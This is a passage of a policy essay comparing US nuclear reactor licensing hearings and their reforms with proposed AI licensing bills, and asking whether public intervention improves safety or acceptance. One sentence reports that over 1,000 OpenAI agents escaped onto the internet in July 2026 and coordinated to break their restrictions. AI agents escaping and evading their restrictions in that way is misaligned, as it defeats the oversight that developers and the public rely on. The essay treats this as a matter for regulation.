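The sceptics can point to cases where years of litigation changed nothing in a plant. Entergy applied in January 2006 to renew the licence of its Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, and a local group, Pilgrim Watch, contested the condition of its buried pipes and the company's estimates of accident costs. Boards ruled for Entergy on both issues and ordered no changes to the plant, and the NRC renewed the licence in May 2012. The four recent combined licence cases that reached an evidentiary hearing also ended with rulings for the applicant or the staff. At Vogtle, the groups got only a plan for storing waste.

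Lawyers for applicants see this as typical. The law firm Orrick complains of long disputes over minor issues. It gives no figures, and its clients would gain from shorter hearings, but the cases lend the complaint some support. Much of the litigation at Shoreham was about who had authority to direct traffic, and the San Onofre dispute was about whether a letter from the staff amounted to a change in the licence.

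Even an unsuccessful challenge can be useful, because people have better reason to rely on a design after a board has heard both sides and found it sound. The benefit is small if the staff's review was thorough, but nobody knows in advance whether it was.

### Counting outcomes

No one appears to have systematically counted how often intervention has improved a plant. Defenders of hearings tend to rely on judges' experience. In 1974 the AEC's appeal panel, ruling on the River Bend plant in Louisiana, wrote that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that boards had examined. The panel gave no numbers, and its members could be expected to think well of the process they worked in.

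A proper count would start with every admitted contention, including those that never reached a hearing, and trace what happened to the part of the plant or analysis in dispute. A researcher would then have to decide how important each change was and whether the staff had already asked for it, and two researchers could easily disagree about both.

Counting wins and losses would be a simpler but misleading way to measure what intervention changed. C-10 lost at Seabrook, but the board added four conditions. At Fermi 3, intervenors complained that building the reactor would harm the eastern fox snake, a threatened species in Michigan. The company wrote a plan to protect the snake, the staff took the plan into account, and the board ruled against the intervenors in 2014. A count would record both cases as defeats and the first Byron decision as a victory, although that decision lasted nine months.

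### Changes made before anyone rules

Companies may also fix weaknesses because they expect a challenge or want to end one, and then no ruling records the change. In the dispute over warm water discharges, for example, utilities first resisted building cooling towers because of their cost. By 1971 most nuclear plants planned or under construction on inland waterways included towers or ponds because, according to the NRC's history, lawsuits, delays and bad publicity had come to cost utilities more than the equipment. That year, Consumers Power settled with the intervenors at its Palisades plant in Michigan by agreeing to add cooling towers and equipment to reduce radioactive releases.

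The same thing can happen in the middle of a case. When the owner of Oyster Creek applied to renew its licence in 2005, opponents argued that it had no plan to keep measuring the thickness of the corroded part of the steel containment. After a board admitted the contention in 2006, the company promised regular measurements, and the board dismissed the contention because the company had fixed the omission. The opponents then argued that the measurements should be more frequent, and lost. The NRC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards were also pressing the company about the corrosion, so it is impossible to tell how much each of them contributed to the change.

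A company's wish to avoid a hearing can also work against safety. Southern California Edison installed the new steam generators at San Onofre without applying for a licence amendment, which would have meant a fuller NRC review and a chance for opponents to request a hearing. The manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, found when it investigated the failure that the designers had considered changes that would have reduced the amount of steam around the tubes. One difficulty was that these changes might have made it harder to avoid an amendment. The extra review was probably a bigger worry than a possible hearing, but applying for an amendment would have opened the way to both.

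Comparing contested plants with uncontested ones would not separate these effects. Opponents choose their cases, often because a plant is close to a city or already has known problems, so contested plants might have worse safety records even if every hearing helped. Hearings would also influence uncontested plants, because their owners would have written their applications knowing that somebody might object.

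### AI questions that can be checked

Intervenors mostly succeeded when they could point to something specific that someone could check, or to an analysis that the agency or company had not done. At Byron, other inspectors could repeat the inspections. At Seabrook, a board could compare the concrete tested in the laboratory with the concrete in the plant. Several questions about a frontier AI model are of this kind.

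Byron's problem would arise whenever a developer relied on people to judge a model's answers. Suppose that 20 contractors marked the model's replies to dangerous requests as harmless or harmful, and an intervenor showed that the developer had never tested the contractors' knowledge of chemistry. A board could order qualified chemists to re-mark a sample of the replies each contractor had judged, and set the required rate of agreement in advance. This would show whether the contractors were competent, but not whether the developer had asked the model the right questions, just as Byron's check could not have found a fault in the design that the inspectors were checking against.

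Seabrook's question, whether a test resembles the real thing, is likely to come up often. A developer may test a model without the web search and programming tools that its customers will use, or test an earlier version than the one it intends to release. An opponent could prove either from the developer's own records. The board could also write conditions like Seabrook's, which require the owner to reassess if a measurement passes a limit. For example, a licence could require new tests whenever the developer gave the model a new tool.

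An intervenor could also show that a developer had left out a subject, as the AEC did before Calvert Cliffs. For example, an application might cover the public's use of the model but not its use inside the company, where employees may have a version with fewer safeguards. If a developer claimed it could withdraw a faulty model from all its customers within an hour, a drill could test the claim, as one tested the evacuation plan at Shoreham.

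Some of the most important questions about AI models are harder to settle. No one has a reliable way to find out whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave the same way when it had an opportunity to do harm, and no one can settle the chance of a catastrophe by repeating a measurement. If a board refused a licence over doubts like these, the developer might have no equivalent of Byron's reinspection to resolve them. The board would then have to keep the model off the market indefinitely or accept weaker evidence than reactor boards are used to.

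A dispute over whether an AI testing method works would resemble the one over emergency cooling, because the same objection would apply to every developer that used the method. A regulator could hold one hearing on the method, with cross-examination, instead of repeating the argument in every licence case. But the AEC's hearing on emergency cooling took a year and a half, and an AI testing method could be obsolete before a hearing that long ended.

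In most of the reactor cases, the AEC's researchers, the NRC's inspectors, the company's own tests or former employees found the fault before the intervenors did. Intervenors in AI cases would depend on similar sources. If the regulator had no inspectors inside the companies and the law did not protect employees who spoke up, outsiders would have few specific faults to bring to a board, and their contentions would tend to be about the general dangers that hearings are worst at settling.

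## Whether hearings make decisions more accepted

Even a hearing that changes nothing in a reactor might make people more willing to accept the reactor, and the AEC hoped hearings would do this. According to an NRC paper, sworn testimony and cross-examination were expected at the time to build public confidence in the AEC's decisions and in the safety of the plants it licensed. When the NRC opened in 1975, it likewise called public participation "a vital ingredient" in establishing confidence in its work, and it quoted that statement in a later rulemaking.

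A hearing might improve the decision, treat the people affected more fairly, and lead them to accept the result, but people often confuse these effects. C-10's case at Seabrook improved the decision, since the board added four conditions, but the group did not accept the ruling and asked the board to reconsider. Similarly, a hearing can treat the losing side fairly without persuading them to accept the result.

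### The hearing nobody requested

The mandatory hearing is a useful test because the NRC must hold one whether or not a reactor has opponents. For most of the past two decades, it came at the end of the staff review. The staff sent the commissioners a paper describing their work, and the commissioners or a licensing board sent written questions to the staff and the applicant, who were the only parties. Sworn witnesses then answered further questions in person, and the commissioners or the board issued a decision.

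In 2005 the chief judge of the licensing boards asked the Commission how thorough this check should be. Applicants and staff in different cases had proposed reviews ranging from reading summaries to examining the whole application. In the NRC's *CLI-05-17 Memorandum and Order* (2005), the Commission told boards to take a "hard look" at the staff's findings and probe the logic and evidence behind them, but not to repeat the staff's work.

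In 2010 the Commission decided to conduct the hearings on combined licences itself. Bowen and colleagues describe the hearing on Turkey Point's two proposed reactors, held on 12 December 2017. The three commissioners then in office listened to presentations by Florida Power & Light and the staff, and asked questions for about 90 minutes. One asked whether the reactors could withstand a storm like Hurricane Irma, which had hit Florida that September, and whether assuming one foot of sea-level rise was cautious enough. He also asked how the site had ranked first in the company's selection process, given that American crocodiles lived nearby. The session lasted a little over four hours, and no member of the public had a role in it.

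The NRC's technical staff spent 5,591 hours on that hearing, mostly on the written material before and after it. That time came to about $1.5 million at the hourly rate the agency charged applicants, and the company may have spent a similar amount. The staff's full review had taken about 89,000 hours, so the hearing added about 6%. The share was probably higher for Hermes, a small test reactor that Kairos Power is building in Tennessee. The Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* gives the NRC's estimates as 1,500 hours for the hearing and 18,000 for the review, or about 8%.

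### What the mandatory hearings found

The Idaho National Laboratory, a government laboratory that works on new reactors, examined 13 of these hearings in *Recommendations to Improve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Licensing and Approval Process* (Burdick, Wagner and Gehin, 2023). The licence or permit came four to seven months after the staff's last major review document, most often six. None of the 13 hearings led to a different conclusion from the staff's on the findings needed for the licence, though the commissioners did add conditions to the licences for Vogtle and V.C. Summer.

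The laboratory, which wants Congress to abolish the mandatory hearing, somewhat overstates the delay by attributing the whole interval to the hearing. The NRC would have needed some of that time to issue the licence anyway. The finding that no hearing changed the staff's conclusions is harder to dispute, but it does not show that the hearings were useless. Engineers who expect commissioners to question them in public may prepare their reviews more carefully, though nobody has measured that effect.

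Defenders of the hearing point to two early site permits from the 2000s. At Clinton, in Illinois, a board complained that the staff had not explained the reasoning in their review well enough for the board to judge it. At North Anna, in Virginia, a dissenting judge found that the environmental impact statement contained too little about alternative sites. The Commission agreed with him about the document but held that the staff's underlying work was adequate, and told the staff to give more detail in future. Both sites got their permits. Bowen and his co-authors dismiss these cases, fairly describing them as disputes over documentation. But a neighbour deciding whether to trust a decision has only the documentation to go on, so better explanations are worth something even if they do not make the plant safer.

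Similarly, in the Vogtle case, the Commission required a programme for testing the plant's squib valves, which an explosive charge opens in an emergency. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had already raised the issue in public, and the Commission could have imposed the condition without a hearing.

### Dorman's testimony

In July 2023 Dan Dorman, then the NRC's executive director for operations and its most senior staff member, testified to a House subcommittee about a bill to end the requirement. He said that removing the hearing "would not significantly affect public confidence" (Norman and Burns 2024, *The NRC Needs Congress to Cut the Red Tape on Licensing Hearings*). When a member asked whether a formal uncontested hearing was necessary for a plant's safety, he replied, "I don't believe it is," according to the Breakthrough Institute.

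Both accounts come from groups that want faster licensing. They are also not independent, because Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, also co-wrote the Columbia University report with Bowen. Geoff Fettus of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had told Congress the opposite in 2016, that abolition would do much harm to public confidence. Nobody appears to have surveyed the public to find out who was right.

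Dorman's prediction is the more plausible one for the hearing as it was then. Presumably few people watched the commissioners question engineers in Maryland, and those who did could not speak. Ending the hearing would not reduce the confidence of people who had never heard of it. By the same reasoning, the hearing can't have created much confidence, although Congress had required it partly for that purpose.

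### The reforms of 2024 and 2026

The AEC asked Congress to drop the hearing requirement in 1974, and the NRC asked again in 2008. Commissioner Peter Lyons argued that a truly fresh review of each application would take a "shadow" NRC, while Commissioner Gregory Jaczko thought the hearings played a "pivotal" part in oversight. Congress kept the requirement, so the agency changed the hearings instead.

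Clark (2024), in *Revisiting the Mandatory Hearing Process at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a paper by the agency's general counsel, gave the commissioners five options. They chose a hearing conducted entirely in writing for power reactors. Clark's outline took about eight weeks, compared with a goal of four months under the existing procedure:

- The staff submit their testimony within a week of finishing the review.
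- States, local governments and tribes have two weeks to file statements.
- The commissioners send any written questions two days later.
- The staff and the applicant have two weeks to answer.
- The commissioners decide about three weeks after that.

The NRC (2024) said the new procedure would make hearings more transparent and more efficient. It made them shorter, but the claim about transparency is weaker, because the public could still read the documents but could no longer watch commissioners press a witness for an answer.

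The final rule of 15 April 2026 went further by removing the environmental findings that the presiding officer had to make in a mandatory hearing. The AEC had introduced these in response to the 1971 *Calvert Cliffs* ruling. The NRC argued that the court had only required the agency to treat environmental issues the same way as safety issues. Its rules had not prescribed any safety findings for the hearing since 2007, so it concluded that they need not prescribe environmental ones either. Because the presiding officer no longer had to make these findings, the hearing no longer had to wait for the staff review.

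The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) made the mandatory hearing a public meeting on 8 June. The meeting takes place near the proposed site, about 30 days after the agency accepts an application for review. A staff facilitator runs it, and no commissioner has to attend. The staff and the applicant share up to an hour to speak, and members of the public then have up to three hours to comment, five minutes each. That allows at most 36 speakers, and fewer if the staff answer questions during that time. People can send written comments for another two weeks, and the staff publish a summary that answers questions they could not answer at the meeting.

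The NRC's best argument for the change is that the public could not participate in the old format. Three Mile Island Alert's best argument against it is that the new public meetings have no binding outcome. Both are right, as the change let the public participate but removed a check on the NRC's staff.

### What is lost without an opponent

The early hearings that the former AEC lawyer Harold Green dismissed as formalities had no outside intervenors. The staff and the applicant had settled their differences beforehand, so neither had a reason to expose a weakness in the application. A judge can still ask good questions then, but no one will produce a rival calculation or appeal against a bad answer.

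The old mandatory hearing partly made up for this by having someone outside the staff review their reasoning. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Senate in 2016 that it filled a gap when there was no contested hearing. The hearing also let commissioners discuss in public subjects that the rules on contentions had kept out. One such subject at Vogtle was Fukushima, which led to Jaczko's dissent. He could have dissented without a hearing, but he would have had less of a public record to cite.

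A check of this kind may matter most after something goes wrong. In 1957 Francis McCune, a vice-president of General Electric, supported either mandatory hearings or a public notice that would let a responsible group request a hearing. He worried that without them opponents could attack the AEC's findings after the fact and leave licence holders insecure. A company benefits from being able to show, years later, that an independent party examined its plant before it opened. The June 2026 meeting cannot provide that evidence, because it takes place before there is a review to examine.

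### Research on fair procedures

Psychologists have studied whether people accept bad outcomes more readily when they think the procedure was fair. *Procedural Justice* (Thibaut and Walker, 1975) describes experiments in which people took part in simulated disputes. Whether they won or lost, participants generally preferred procedures in which the two sides, rather than the judge, controlled the presentation of evidence.

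Later researchers separated the effect of having a say from the effect of having influence. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave students a task and a target for how much of it to complete. Some could comment before the experimenter set the target, some could comment only afterwards, when it could no longer change, and some could not comment at all. The students who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards still rated it fairer than those who could not comment did. People seem to value being heard for its own sake, perhaps because it shows respect.

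Tyler (1990) studied the question outside the laboratory in *Why People Obey the Law*. He surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who thought officials had treated them fairly were more likely to regard the authorities as legitimate, even when the case had gone against them.

This research supports the idea that hearings help people accept decisions, but the effect has limits that matter for reactors. Skitka and Mullen (2002) surveyed the same Americans before and after federal agents removed Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy, from his relatives' house in Miami, and again after he returned to Cuba. People with strong moral convictions about the case judged its fairness largely by whether it ended as they wanted. Many committed opponents of nuclear power probably judge reactor decisions the same way.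 *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) found across many experiments that fair procedures made people more willing to accept decisions, but that getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more.

Reactor hearings also differ from most of these studies because few of the people affected take part. Perhaps a dozen members of an intervening group attend, while hundreds of thousands of people live within 50 miles of the reactor. Neighbours who never hear of the case cannot be influenced by its fairness. The informal procedure adopted in 2004 also moved most of the questioning from the parties to the judges, which Thibaut and Walker's participants would probably have liked less.

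The new mandatory hearing is better timed, since people speak before the NRC decides. Whether they feel heard will depend on what the staff do with their comments. The Commission expects its staff to consider comments "as appropriate", and a speaker who finds no trace of her point in the finished review may be angrier than if nobody had asked her.

### The National Research Council's review

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and is unrelated to the NRC, reviewed the evidence on environmental decisions in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008). The panel concluded that participation, when done well, improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions and helps everyone involved take part in later ones. It also found that participation done badly can fail to bring these benefits and sometimes does harm.

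Its conditions concern the agency more than the public. The agency should be clear about what it wants from participation, commit to using the results, and provide enough money and staff. It should involve people early enough to affect the decision, include the full range of people with an interest, and let them help define the problem. On scientific questions, it should make the information available, state its assumptions and uncertainties, and arrange for independent review.

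Contested reactor hearings meet some of these conditions well but not others. A board must answer each admitted contention in writing, and its judges do not report to the staff whose work they examine. But intervenors get no public money, must fit their concerns to questions the NRC has already defined, and have usually faced a staff that had already taken a position. The June 2026 meeting is open to everyone and comes early, but it offers no independent review and does not commit the agency to changing anything.

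The panel drew on experiments and many case studies, including 239 that Beierle and Cayford (2002) compared in *Democracy in Practice*. Beierle and Cayford found that success depended more on how the agency ran the process than on the issue or the history of conflict. Intensive methods, such as negotiation, did better than public meetings and hearings. But some of the negotiated agreements came about because groups or subjects had been left out, so those who accepted the result did not always include the people who would have objected. Few of these processes resembled a trial before judges, so the review is better evidence about public participation in general than about licensing boards.

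### The complaint that the decision is already made

Ebbin and Kasper (1974), in *Citizen Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy*, studied how opponents used technical information in AEC licensing cases. They concluded that the hearings came after the decision had in effect been made. By the time a board held a hearing, the AEC staff had spent months working through the application with the company and supported the result. Opponents then had to challenge that position with little money and few experts of their own.

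Green reached a similar conclusion that year in an article that called public participation in reactor licensing "the great delusion". The NRC hired Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, to lead an investigation of the Three Mile Island accident, and his 1980 report called the licensing process "a sham" insofar as its purpose was to resolve every safety issue in public. A similar complaint dates to 1957, when Benjamin Sigal, a lawyer for one of the unions in the Fermi 1 case, objected that the AEC was holding the hearing during construction.

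The results are consistent with the complaint, since the staff's conclusions survived both the mandatory hearings and the recent contested ones on combined licences. Intervenors won in 2012, when a board held that the company proposing a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs could not have a licence because a French utility owned it, but the staff had already reached the same view. The 1984 Byron case comes closer to a board overruling the staff, although the plant got its licence nine months later.

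But boards would mostly agree with the staff even if they were entirely fair, so a high success rate at the hearing does not prove that anyone prejudged the case. The staff send applicants questions for years, and companies fix their applications or give up, so the applications that survive should mostly be good. The NRC denied Oklo's application in 2022 without any hearing.

The critics still have a reasonable complaint about how intervenors are treated. If the real choices are made in exchanges between the staff and the company, an intervenor who arrives afterwards joins too late to influence them, however fair the judges are. The 2026 rules on contested hearings may help by moving the evidence to an earlier stage, though they leave less time to prepare it.

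### Evidence on trust and acceptance

Many polls cover nuclear power, but few cover licensing. Gallup found that support for using nuclear energy rose from 44% of Americans in 2016 to 61% in 2025. Reactor hearings changed little for most of that period, so the rise must have other causes, such as concern about energy supplies and the climate. Surveys by Bisconti Research, which works for the nuclear industry, have repeatedly found support of about 80% or more among people living within ten miles of a plant. These people have lived near a working reactor, often benefiting from its jobs and tax revenue, and some opponents may have moved away.

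In *The Future of Nuclear Power*, Whitfield and colleagues (2009) found in a national survey that people who trusted the institutions governing nuclear power saw less risk in it and viewed it more favourably. Trust therefore seems to matter, but the survey cannot show that hearings produce it. People who already like nuclear power may also be more inclined to trust its regulators.

Opponents' actions after losing are better documented. The Vogtle groups went to court, and the Mothers for Peace contested Diablo Canyon's fuel storage for nearly a decade. At Seabrook, the NRC issued construction permits in 1976 after a contested hearing, and the following spring police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site. The Comanche Peak dispute instead ended in a 1988 settlement, which also gave Juanita Ellis a seat on the committee that reviewed the plant's operations. This gave her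 a continuing say in how the plant ran, which a board ruling would not have done.

These cases show that a hearing does not by itself lead committed opponents to accept a decision. They provide little evidence about everyone else, such as uneasy neighbours who might have been reassured to know that somebody had challenged the plant. Comparing acceptance of contested and uncontested plants is no more reliable than comparing their safety, because opponents choose which plants to contest.

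The mandatory hearing avoids that problem because it applies to every new reactor. The NRC could survey people near each proposed site before and after the new public meeting, and again after the licensing decision, to ask whether they knew of the meeting, thought it fair and accepted the result. Residents near reactors licensed under the written procedure of 2024, such as TerraPower's in Kemmerer, would provide a rough comparison. The communities differ, and few reactors have gone through either procedure, so the first results would be weak. Any new regulator, including one for AI, could collect the same information from its first case.

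## The case for and against public participation in AI licensing

In December 2026, an American company could still train and release an AI model without a federal licence. Members of Congress had proposed several ways to change that, and one AI company had drafted its own bill. Most of these proposals would let officials stop a dangerous model, but few would let anyone except the developer dispute their decisions.

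### The 2023 proposals

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman's call for an AI licensing agency in May 2023. That September they published a one-page framework for a law. Under it, an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Applicants would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. The public could consult a database of incidents, and people harmed by a model could sue, but the public would have no say in who got a licence.

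Two months earlier, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI had published *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe, and that copies spread quickly. They wanted regulators to set safety standards, make developers register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences. Outside experts would examine the models, and industry, academics and civil society would help to write the standards. Interested groups could therefore influence the rules but not decisions on particular licences.

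### Bills in Congress

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department that could take up to 90 days to review a model before release and block it if its safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber threats were too weak. A blocked developer could have asked for a second review and then appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill set up no such process for people who thought the office had approved a dangerous model. It lapsed when that Congress ended.

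Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would make developers of the largest models join a testing programme at the Energy Department before releasing them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. Developers would have to hand over what the department asked for, including model weights, but their models would not have to pass the tests. The department would also have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including licensing requirements. The testing would be classified, and the bill gives the public no role. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee that has the bill, became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

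The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would license inspectors instead of AI models. Each of the largest developers would hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to report at least every six months on whether the developer's controls on catastrophic risk were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

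Members of the public could comment on the department's rules, read a redacted version of each report and report safety incidents confidentially. The department would have to review incident reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the public. A state attorney general who had joined the scheme could ask the department to review an excessive redaction, but the bill gives private citizens no such right. It also exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan began reworking the bill after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The changes it lists include wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help to build new models, but none would give the public a part in decisions.

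Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Developers would publish safety plans and reports on new models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The public could read these but could not contest a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

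Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. The final text would determine whether people could sue over a breach of that duty.

### Pauses and charters

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a new federal department has rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would license laboratories and authorise their work, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. When he announced the bill, Sanders said that "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation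 to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). But the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions no outside body except an advisory board of AI experts.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a plan without bill text, would give the public a larger role (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). A company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter approved by Congress, renewable every ten years, and smaller companies would need one from a new authority. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and certified non-profits could test systems already in use. Each company's board would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. These two directors would see more of the company than any reactor intervenor does, but directors usually owe duties to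 the company, and the rest of the board could outvote them.

Reactor law lets both a refused applicant and a losing intervenor appeal. The AI bills that provide for an appeal or a judge's approval do so to protect the developer. One justification is that a ban takes something valuable from one identifiable company, while an approval may expose millions of people to a small risk each. But this arrangement also means that officials must be ready to defend a decision to block a model and may never have to defend an approval.

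### People who did not choose the risk

Sanders appeals to consent, arguing that a few companies are creating a danger for everyone else, so everyone else should have a say. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October essay in Common Dreams, adds that the law usually lets companies put other people at risk because victims can be compensated, but nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe. The essay uses this to argue for licensing. The same reasoning also supports hearing objections before a release, since a lawsuit afterwards would be too late.

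The FRONTIER Act adds another reason for public participation, perhaps unintentionally. It treats a model's risk as acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh it. An engineer can estimate how much a model would help a terrorist or a cancer researcher, but deciding how much risk to accept for how much benefit is not an engineering question. The bill initially leaves that judgement to the verification organisation.

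One argument against public hearings is that voters already choose the people who make such decisions. Members of Congress answer to everyone in their districts, whereas an intervening group answers only to its members. People who would benefit from a model, such as patients waiting for a drug it might help find, also rarely join hearings. But elections don't decide whether a company's tests of a particular model were good enough.

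A regulator could test the argument from consent by recording who took part in its first cases. The argument would look sound if hospitals, network operators and patients brought evidence about harms they faced. If a few national organisations filed similar objections to every model, it would be hard to claim that they spoke for the people at risk.

### Capture

Regulators may come to depend on the companies they oversee for information, staff and even their ideas about what is reasonable. As a remedy, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that public-interest groups see whatever the regulator sees, join its negotiations with companies and have the same power as the regulator to take a company to court. A company would then have to win over a public-interest group as well as the regulator, and the group would see if the regulator gave in too easily.

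AI regulation looks vulnerable to industry influence because so few organisations can build or thoroughly test a frontier model. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but evaluators would still hope to be hired again. The FRONTIER Act would require verification organisations to show that they are independent of the industry, and Congress's auditors to report every year on whether they are.

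Sceptics can answer that participation often strengthens industry's influence. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters (2011) studied the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry contacted the agency far more than public-interest groups did, both before and after it proposed a rule. Anyone could comment, but companies could afford to do so repeatedly. Capture may also happen too early for a hearing to prevent it, because an intervenor in a licence case would be arguing about rules that companies had already shaped. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation, and 15 mentioned agenda-setting.

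The risk of regulatory capture is a better argument for funding participants than for holding open hearings, and it supports involving them when the regulator writes its rules as well as when it applies them. If the regulator published a log of its contacts, people could see whether outside groups came close to having as much contact with its staff as the companies did, and whether the staff changed their position more often when that happened.

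### What outsiders notice

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that companies' own tests miss flaws, and that outside researchers need legal protection when they look for flaws and a standard way to report them. Developers have missed problems. Sanders' office points out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had gotten onto the internet in July 2026 and coordinated to break their restrictions.

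No intervenor would have noticed that episode sooner, because it happened on systems that outsiders could not see. Reactor intervenors, too, mostly relied on faults that others had found. If someone used Longpre and colleagues' argument to support hearings, opponents could reply that a researcher who finds a flaw needs a way to report it, not a hearing. A reporting system costs less, is faster, and works after release, when most people first encounter the model.

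Whether that is enough depends on what companies do with the reports. At Comanche Peak, the owner re-examined its pipe supports only because a board made it do so, after the NRC's staff had found little wrong with them. Researchers could track a large sample of reported AI flaws and count how many the developers confirmed, how many they fixed and how long the fixes took. Hearings would add little if companies fixed serious flaws promptly, but if they disputed or ignored many that turned out to be real, outsiders would need someone with the power to make companies respond.

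### Delay as a veto

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that lawyers overrate procedure as a source of legitimacy and as protection against capture. Each additional requirement gives a well-funded opponent another way to slow an agency down, so the agency does less or acts informally. People also judge a government by whether it gets things done, so an agency slowed by its own rules can lose their trust even if it listens carefully.

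The worry for AI licensing is that an intervenor with a weak but admissible case could prolong a hearing until the model was obsolete, even without persuading the board to refuse a licence.

Reactor hearings have rarely worked like this, but an AI model loses its lead so quickly that the reactor record only partly answers Bagley's argument. A regulator could run practice cases before the law took effect to see how often a hearing would finish after the regulator was otherwise ready to decide.

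Bagley's argument is mainly about agencies that want to regulate an industry and cannot do it quickly, so it also applies to procedures that protect companies. In AI, the procedure most likely to cause delay is the developer's right to contest a ban. Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a judge before it could stop a model that was about to cause a catastrophe, while an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would take effect as soon as the developer received it. People who oppose public hearings because they cause delay would also need to justify the delay caused by a developer's hearing.

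### Expertise and secrets

Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public fears distort the regulation of risk. People worry most about dramatic and unfamiliar dangers, politicians respond, and agencies spend large sums on tiny hazards while neglecting bigger ones. He wanted a small corps of experienced civil servants, insulated from politics, to set priorities. Opponents of public participation in AI licensing could adopt his argument, since few people can assess a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and most who are qualified to do so work for developers.

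Secrecy makes the problem worse, because experts can contribute little without seeing the evidence. The NRC's protective orders are one way to share some of it. The bills mostly take the simpler approach of restricting the evidence to the government, the developer and its approved assessors.

One reply to Breyer is that experts inside an institution share its blind spots. A licensing board also does not act on public fear alone, because its judges admit only specific objections supported by evidence. A useful experiment would give the same safety case to a developer's staff, the regulator's staff and a funded outside team. Judges who did not know which team had written each list of faults would then compare the lists. If the outside team found no serious faults that the others had missed, that would be strong evidence for Breyer's side.

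### Speed and national security

President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as the work of "negative forces", according to The Straits Times. A more careful argument is that American models help the military and intelligence agencies, other countries are building their own models, and a public hearing could delay a model and reveal its weaknesses to an adversary. The 2024 bill from Romney and his colleagues declared that the domestic industry should keep its advantage over foreign adversaries.

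Its sponsors nevertheless accepted a review of up to 90 days, so they did not think that every week was critical. The government has also imposed a delay itself. Export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its most advanced models on 12 June 2026. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The halt did not ruin the company, which by October was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. The halt also took place without a public hearing, which shows that officials can keep emergency powers outside a hearing process.

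None of this proves that a longer pause would be harmless. The main evidence would be how far foreign models lag behind American ones and whether they catch up during delays. A hearing of a few weeks would do little harm to security if the gap is several months and stays that way, but almost any hearing would do serious harm if the gap is a few weeks. Military versions could follow a separate process in either case. The FRONTIER Act already lets a developer postpone its public report on a model that it supplies confidentially for security reasons.

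### Whether to license at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose licences meant to stop powerful AI models from spreading. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that such licences would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power in a few companies and would leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks. In their view, most safety work belongs where people use a model, since the same answer can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools.

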